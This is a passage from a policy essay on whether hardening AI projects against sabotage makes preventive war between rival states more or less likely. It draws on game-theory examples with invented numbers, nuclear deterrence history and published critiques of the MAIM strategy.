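David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, argues that MAIM would need punishment even if projects stayed vulnerable to sabotage, because sabotage only delays them. Engineers can restart a corrupted training run from the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not seen a game in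 which spying, cyberattacks or missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

A government that hopes to dominate the world will probably accept a delay, so Abecassis thinks MAIM's threats would have to extend to other targets. He considers this far more dangerous. Strategists often regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate.

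### Sabotage and war compared

An example with invented numbers shows how hardening changes the rival's choices. As in the model of the closing window, the rival would lose 100 from a breakout, and a response is worthwhile if the rival would lose less by responding than the response can be expected to save it.

| Response | Cost to the rival | Chance of stopping a breakout | Worthwhile if the chance of a breakout is above |
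|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 5 | 60% | About 8% |
| War | 60 | 70% | About 86% |

If the rival puts the chance of a breakout at 30% and can still use sabotage, it expects to lose 17: 5 from carrying out the sabotage and 12 from the chance that a breakout succeeds anyway. If hardening has made sabotage useless, the rival does nothing and expects to lose 30, because going to war would raise its expected loss to 69. Hardening therefore prevents the sabotage but increases the rival's expected loss by 13.

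At 90%, the rival expects to lose 41 with sabotage, 87 with war and 90 if it does nothing. While sabotage is possible, the rival has no reason to choose war, which itself adds 55 more to its losses than sabotage does and is only slightly more likely to work. Without sabotage, war becomes the best option by a narrow margin, so hardening prevents many small attacks but leaves war as the rival's only means of attack.

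Whether hardening leads to more wars depends on how often sabotage itself leads to war. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, the rival puts the chance of a breakout at 5% in 35 crises, at 30% in 60, and at 90% in 5. If it can use sabotage, it does so in the 65 crises where the chance is at least 30%. If it can't, it goes to war in the 5 where the chance is 90%. If one act of sabotage in 20 led to war, exposed projects would cause about three wars and hardened ones five. If one in 10 did, exposed projects would cause six or seven. The two totals would be equal at one in 13.

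Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet or the wrecked workshop at Natanz, which suggests that sabotage seldom leads straight to war. But Iran was much weaker than the states it blamed, and a great power might react differently. The example also doesn't show whether hardening would change how often crises occur. The owner of a hardened AI project may take more risks once it no longer fears sabotage, which would lead to more crises in which its rival is nearly certain of a breakout.

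A rival that can no longer rely on sabotage could cut off trade instead of going to war. Suppose the rival would lose 15 by doing so and had a one in four chance of making the owner stop. Cutting off trade would then be worthwhile above 60%, and the rival would never do better by going to war. War would be the only option left if the owner would ignore economic pressure. The owner might well ignore it, because a government that expects an overwhelming advantage can also expect to recover its losses later.

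The example favors war by assuming that success ends the threat permanently, whereas the July 2026 strike model predicts a delay of a few years. If success prevented only half the loss from a breakout, sabotage would be worthwhile when the rival put the chance of a breakout above about 17%, but war would not be worthwhile even if the rival was certain of one.

### Would the owner believe the threat?

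Suppose the owner would gain 100 from a breakout, lose 60 in a war, and lose 10 repairing the damage from sabotage. If the owner is sure that the rival will use sabotage, the owner has a 40% chance of success and an average gain of 30, so it goes ahead. If the owner is sure that the rival will go to war, it has a 30% chance of success and an average loss of 30, so it holds back. If the owner is unsure which response to expect, it holds back only if it puts the chance of war above about 77%.

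A rival could therefore mean its threat and still fail to deter. If the rival is 90% sure of a breakout and ready to fight, but the owner sees an even chance of a bluff, the owner will go ahead and the two will be at war. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers a threat that is "real but not believed" one of the main ways MAIM could fail. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after gambling, correctly, that nobody would do enough to stop it.

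Average outcomes may understate how much a threat deters. Abecassis observes that governments are often risk-averse, so leaders might hold back from a gamble that looked favourable on average. But they might also gamble for fear that the other side would get there first.

His checklist for successful deterrence has seven conditions, which come to roughly this:

1. The owner can't do what the rival fears without crossing a red line.
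2. The rival can tell when the owner crosses it.
3. The rival can explain clearly where it is.
4. The owner believes the rival is able to carry out its threat.
5. The owner believes the rival is willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the owner stands to gain.
7. The owner's leaders take costs and benefits into account.

Hardening makes the sixth condition easier to meet, since a war would hurt the owner more than a wrecked training run would. It makes monitoring harder, because a bunker or a disconnected network hides more of the work. It does the most harm to willingness, because a government that threatens war has to convince the owner that it would accept enormous losses of its own, while sabotage takes mainly skill and a saboteur may never have to admit to it.

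MAIM's supporters hope that threats would also persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a rival needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The rival could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to AI until the AI project's owner let inspectors in. He says this appears to be unprecedented, and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

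### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as recognisable as a nuclear missile launch, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model that writes better software is probably also better at AI research, so a red line around automated research could easily cover ordinary products.

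Gradual progress weakens a threat of war more than a threat of sabotage. If each new model added 2 percentage points to the rival's estimate of the chance of a breakout, starting from zero, sabotage would become worthwhile at the fifth model and war at the 43rd. By then the models' owner might be too strong to attack.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the objections to MAIM that he made at RAND with Rehman and Karl Mueller. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack, so its rival would have to act while the evidence was still weak, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

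Hardening could make a mistake more likely. *Against racing to AGI* imagines a state that has begun to hide its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the work is happening in a particular data center, and considers firing missiles at it to show that the threat was serious. If the rival could have hacked the computers there, it might have discovered its error, and a mistaken cyberattack would have done far less harm than a missile strike.

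Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025. They propose a red line at fully automated AI research but deny that deterrence needs precise lines. They argue that laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people, and that governments can explain what they will not tolerate as events unfold. If talking fails, they say, early and limited attacks can show a project's owner that it has gone too far.

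They also argue that many of the complaints are about the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states under any policy. This is a fair point, since naming the idea won't lead a government to war over AI if it would never otherwise fight one. But hardening could still matter, because a frightened government may behave very differently if it has no mild options.

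Their idea of sending a message through limited attacks works only if the rival has a limited way to attack. Delaney likewise argues for starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would give both sides time to negotiate. Once a project is hardened, its owner can still tell from a failed cyberattack that the rival is unhappy, but also learns that its defences work. The rival might then have to use a missile to send its next message.

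Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can monitor a project and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja also worry about hardening because they expect a secretive, heavily hardened race to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia would lose more than China if sabotage and theft stopped working, because China could hope to catch up by its own efforts and Russia probably could not.

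*Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence could become unstable even if only some rivals were unable to sabotage a project, or if their sabotage did too little damage. For example, an American project might be vulnerable to China's best hackers but not to Russia's, and Russia would then have to choose between accepting the project and threatening war.

### Nuclear retaliation

Threats of war are harder to believe when the country that owns the AI project has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would therefore run some risk of nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project, and probably a larger one by firing missiles at it. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

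Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat to defend vague red lines. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test it. This shows that a vague threat can deter, but this threat protects American infrastructure from attack. If it covered data centers as well, it would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. A state's threat to retaliate for an attack on its own territory is also more credible than a threat to start a war over research in another country.

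In the example, even certainty of a breakout would not justify a war that cost the rival more than 70. If a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as a breakout, even a 1% chance of the fighting turning nuclear would raise the cost to that limit. But leaders who thought a breakout would destroy their state might consider it about as bad as a nuclear war, and could then accept a much larger risk of one.

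Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker who wanted only a delay would need to hit fewer, perhaps several dozen based on the strike model, but even that would be a very large attack on a nuclear power.

The most extreme measures on Delaney's list are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage electronics across much of the country. He thinks a few of these explosions could set AI development back by years, and that American defences probably couldn't intercept every missile. Rock might shield the chips in a bunker, but much of the grid that powers them would fail. Such an attack could stop a project that conventional bombs can't reach. It would also be an attack on the whole population,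 which makes it hard to threaten convincingly over an AI project.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM, harden its AI projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. If China responded by threatening war unless the work stopped, each government would be threatening a war it did not want and hoping the other was bluffing. Mazarr would instead combine protection with reassurance.

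### Delaney's estimates

Delaney has put rough probabilities on the argument, assuming that the United States is ahead. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

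The same figures imply a 42% chance of such attacks and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That second outcome might not lead to a world war, but it is the one most likely to, and it is not much less likely than success. All three figures are one researcher's judgment.

The estimates also cover every method of attack from hacking to nuclear weapons, and Delaney thinks the mildest methods are by far the most likely. If hardening ruled those out, the chance of a Chinese attack would have to fall far. If it fell from 60% to 15%, for example, there would be about a 6% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and about a 4% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses.

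The second figure is probably too low, because Delaney lists hardened underground data centers among the reasons the United States might carry on under attack. Even so, as in the comparison of sabotage and war, attacks become fewer but more dangerous.

These estimates would change if the two countries were already at war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if fighting had broken out over Taiwan. In the example, if attacking the other side's AI project carried an extra cost of 10 for a rival already at war, the attack would be worthwhile above about 14%. Many of the attacks on nuclear sites also came during existing wars.

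### Cuba in 1962

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. But they do not rule out war, because the United States risked one with the Soviet Union in 1962 over nuclear missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI systems were clearly and rapidly improving themselves.

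The Cuban crisis supports them in one way they don't mention. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, told his colleagues that the missiles did little to change the military balance. If one president would risk nuclear war over those missiles, another might do so over a project that seemed likely to overturn the balance. President Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union that September not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet government went ahead in secret, so even a fairly clear red line failed to deter it.

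Kennedy also had limited time to act, since the missiles would be harder to attack safely once they were ready to fire. Some of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites at once, but the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. He chose a naval blockade, which let him pressure the Soviet Union without firing on anyone and left time to negotiate.

A similar step against a hardened AI project is hard to think of. The closest might be a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade would not affect chips already installed, and Rendall and colleagues see Taiwan as one of the places where an AI race could turn into a war.

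Kennedy's threat was also easier to believe than a Chinese threat over an American data center would be. Photographs showed the missile sites, and their purpose was clear. The United States had far stronger forces around Cuba, whereas China would have to strike across an ocean at its rival's own territory. The Soviet Union could comply by shipping the missiles home, and American aircraft could watch them leave. The United States would find it much harder to prove that it had stopped a line of research inside a mountain.

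Kennedy combined his threats with concessions. He promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a vulnerable type that Wohlstetter had thought might provoke a war. A Chinese government that threatened war over American AI would probably have to offer something too, such as limits on its own AI work.

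## When would protected AI projects make conflict less likely?

In the closing-window model, the rival expected to lose 26 by attacking and 30 by waiting, so it attacked. A modest change in any one of four numbers would have made waiting the better choice, even though the rival was about to lose its ability to attack.

| What changes | Value in the example | The rival waits if the value is |
|---|---|---|
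| Chance that an attack works | 80% | below about 67% |
| Cost of attacking | 20 | above 24 |
| Loss from a breakout | 100 | below about 83 |
| Chance that the owner intends a breakout | 30% | below 25% |

Hardening lowers the first number. Protection looks most stabilizing when something else is moving the other three in the right direction too.

### Making an attack look pointless

Frelinger and Mueller designed their AGI Rideout strategy to avoid a strategic disaster whatever the outcome of the race to AGI, and to preserve American options in a world with advanced AI. They do not claim that it would win the race or slow it down. Under the strategy, the United States would make its whole AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The name recalls nuclear planning, in which a force "rides out" an attack if it can survive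 a first strike and still respond.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, lists the protective measures as hardening, spare capacity, dispersal and protection for staff. It also mentions two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI.

Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues explains why he expects resilience to deter attacks. He divides the ways of discouraging an attack on AI into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and making peace more attractive. Threats and rewards work only if the attacker believes them. Protection depends much less on belief, because an attacker must account for a spare data center whatever he thinks of American promises. The drawback is that the owner bears most of the burden of protection in advance, partly through slower work.

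Mueller also points out that protection deters an attack only if the attacker would lose something by trying it. A government that would lose almost nothing may as well try, even if the attack will probably fail. In the example, a rival that would lose 20 by launching a strike gives up once the chance of success drops below 67%. A cyberattack that would lose it only 5 stays worthwhile until the chance drops below 17%, and one that would lose it 1 until the chance drops below about 3%. Spare buildings could therefore deter missile strikes long before better computer security deterred cyberattacks. That would still be useful, since missile strikes are much more likely to start a war.

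The 67% threshold is not far below the 80% in the original example. If the owner quickly cut the chance of a successful strike to 65%, perhaps by keeping spare chips and electrical equipment at several existing sites, the rival would have no reason to attack while the owner dug a bunker. But if the rival thought a breakout was 60% likely, the owner would have to cut that chance to about 33% before digging.

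The United States may already have reached this point. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of its AI ecosystem make it hard to attack effectively, and the July 2026 strike model predicts that even a large attack would gain the attacker only a few years. A country whose AI work depended on a few big clusters would be in more danger while it hardened them.

The blog review objects that Beijing could see these measures as preparation for a breakout. A partial answer in Mueller's chapter is that most measures that protect AI add little offensive power. That is more convincing for spare capacity at commercial sites than for a bunker, because a breakout doesn't need offensive power until it has succeeded.

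### What the loser of the race would still have

A country would be less afraid of losing the AI race if it believed its nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. Fearon argues that they would, even against a rival with superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but still can't safely invade it.

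Fearon compares a war between conventional armies to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side has a large advantage. He compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. Winning an AI race could make a country much richer and better armed, but the loser could still destroy some of the winner's cities.

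A country that had fallen behind could keep its deterrent by cutting its command systems off more thoroughly from outside networks, or by stationing missile submarines in large lakes that enemy submarine-hunters can't reach. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences. Fearon suggests a state could even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, much as gangs smuggle drugs.

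Efforts to restore deterrence, such as hiding nuclear bombs in foreign cities, would take time, and Fearon accepts that they could be dangerous and expensive. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, surviving the transition might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". Fearon would probably reply that new weapons still need factories, trained forces and thousands of small decisions.

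The loser could also suffer badly without an invasion. For example, Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But his argument can hold even if the rival would still lose something. A rival that sees a 30% chance of a breakout holds off if its loss from one would be less than 83 instead of 100. If it is 90% sure, the loss would have to be less than about 28.

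The owner's nuclear weapons make attacking its project more dangerous, while the rival's own weapons limit what it would lose by waiting. The nuclear record suggests that the owner's weapons prevent attacks more reliably. Israel had nuclear weapons when it attacked Syria's reactor in 2007 and Iran's nuclear plants in 2025, but evidently did not think they made it safe to live with a Syrian or Iranian bomb. Neither Syria nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China could have in 1969, and the Soviet Union did not attack its nuclear plants.

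The countermeasures that Frelinger and Mueller want would also reduce the loss from coming second. If the United States could cope with new Chinese weapons, it would have less reason to attack a Chinese project, so the strategy might restrain Washington as well as Beijing. But the countermeasures would have to leave China's nuclear deterrent intact, because a defence that could stop most Chinese missiles would increase what China stood to lose. Schelling made a similar argument about defending cities.

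The countermeasures also depend on good intelligence. According to the blog review, the strategy contradicts itself here, because it assumes that a state probably couldn't tell when a rival was close to AGI but would spot dangerous uses of AI in time to respond. A new missile or drone is probably easier to spot, since armed forces have to build and test it, but a new cyberweapon might give no warning.

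### Mazarr's bet on gradual change

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States avoids using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
2. American intelligence agencies learn as much as they can about Chinese AI, and about accidents and misuse anywhere.
3. The United States keeps investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
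4. The country becomes more resilient. It disperses, conceals and defends its AI sites, but also protects its infrastructure, improves its computer security and prepares the public for disruption.

He regards resilience as the most important. It is meant partly to preserve the ability to retaliate by many means, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Protection would help because a promise not to attack is easier to believe if an attack would achieve little. Protection and promises of restraint therefore support each other, but protection undermines MAIM's threats.

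Protection does not make the owner's promise to forgo a breakout any more believable, which was the harder problem in the closing-window argument. Mazarr responds that a sudden breakout is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and companies would have to manufacture products, so neither side would suddenly gain an advantage in everything. If he is right, a rival has no reason to expect that waiting past a particular date would be disastrous.

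He concedes that one clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this. The obvious candidate is AI systems taking over AI research, the step MAIM's supporters fear most.

But if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a rival has little reason to launch a preventive attack on an unprotected project either, so hardening would do little to prevent one. Hardening would have the most effect, whether stabilizing or destabilizing, in a sudden transition, which he thinks is unlikely.

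If AI progress were gradual, states would have reasons to build resilience other than seeking a breakout. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to recur, as accidents do with other complex technologies. He argues that countries good at coping with accidents, misuse and disruption could eventually outperform the winner of the initial race. If many states build spare capacity and make recovery plans for this reason, a rival will learn very little from these preparations about who wants a breakout.

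### The leader may be the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash (2025) also reached a fairly reassuring conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They developed a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war, applied it to AGI, and examined three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

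Their second finding is that preventive war is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from a state trying to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. Even so, leaders may not stay calm if they come to expect a great deal from AGI. The newsletter Import AI answered the paper's opening question, whether the race will make war more likely, with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

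The finding about monopolies suggests that the state in the lead is at least as worrying as the frightened state that has fallen behind, which is the one MAIM's supporters mostly worry about. The leader would already have AGI, so it would know what a monopoly was worth, and it might have new weapons that made an attack easier. It would also have good reason to think that its rival could succeed. In the example, a leader 90% sure that its rival would soon catch up would attack to avoid a loss of only about 28.

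But a state that loses its monopoly on AGI still has the technology, so the loss may be small. The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s, which Truman let end without a war.

If the leader is more likely to attack, the follower's project needs protection more than the leader's. An agreement to leave both projects unprotected would expose the follower to attack by a rival that already had AGI. If the follower's project were hardened, the leader would have less chance of keeping its monopoly by force. But the follower would need to harden early. If it started building a bunker only after the leader had AGI, the leader would have the usual reason to attack before the bunker was ready, and perhaps better weapons.

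### If both sides protect their projects

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the choice between cooperation and sabotage. In the simplest game, played only once, the two sides sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

An example with invented numbers shows how protection could change this. Two countries, A and B, each get a payoff of 10 if nobody interferes with their AI work. Successful sabotage raises the saboteur's payoff by 2 and lowers the victim's by 8. Protecting a project lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and makes sabotage fail, and a failed attempt lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1.

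| Who has protection | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both sabotage | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | A sabotages B | 11 | 2 |
| Both | Nobody sabotages | 9 | 9 |

If neither country has protection, each gains 2 from sabotage whatever the other does, so both do it. If both have protection, sabotage is a waste of effort. The situation is dangerous when only A has protection, because A can sabotage B without fearing the same in return. B then has a strong reason to protect itself quickly, and A has a strong reason to sabotage B before it is protected. The two countries would be safer if they hardened their projects at about the same pace.

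But once both projects were safe from sabotage, both countries would be free to race. Mutual sabotage is wasteful, but it slows both projects down. Suppose an unhindered race could produce AI that nobody controls, a loss of 60 for each country. If the race raised the chance of that outcome by more than about 8 percentage points, both countries would do better to stay unprotected and keep sabotaging each other.

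Researchers disagree too much about that risk for such an example to settle the question. Protection might even make companies a little more careful, since a company that expects sabotage has one more reason to hurry. But safer data centers wouldn't ease each country's fear that the other will finish first.

Root extends the model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. These shared risks could give the two sides reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. As with a ban on fortification, the best time to agree on limits may be before the two sides harden their projects. In this case, protection would make war less likely but would not make the AI itself safer.

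### What to protect, and when

Mueller warns that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But a government could protect only part of its AI sector. For example, it could harden the sites that run finished models for hospitals, banks and emergency services, and leave its largest training sites, which rivals fear more, above ground. An attack on the training sites could then delay the next model without crippling the economy, and the government would have less reason to respond with a major war.

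The protected chips could also do AI research, and a rival could not tell from satellite images whether they were being used that way, so it would be hard to keep AI research separate from the chips' other uses. In the strike model, even a small protected reserve makes sabotage less effective.

Protection against spies could worry a rival more than protection against bombs. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use than they do. China would then want to spy on American projects, and wrecking them would be counterproductive. Spare buildings, which protect against bombing, would not interfere with this plan, but security good enough to keep out Chinese spies would. If China could no longer learn from the American projects, it might think harder about stopping them. Companies have more reason to fear theft than bombing, so they may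 favor the kind of protection that is worse for stability.

Timing may matter as much as the choice of what to protect. If the rival in the example puts the chance of a breakout at only 10%, it expects to lose 22 by attacking now and 10 by letting the owner finish a bunker, so the owner can build it safely. If the rival puts the chance at 30%, building the same bunker provokes an attack. Hardening is safest when rivals are least worried, but that is also when a government finds the expense hardest to justify.

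According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China seemed to expect a sudden, decisive shift in power when he wrote his essay. The two governments have since announced their Super Intelligence Dialogue, so this may be changing. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell the military power AGI would bring. But he notes that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with AI companies, which have strong incentives to make them because the claims attract investment.
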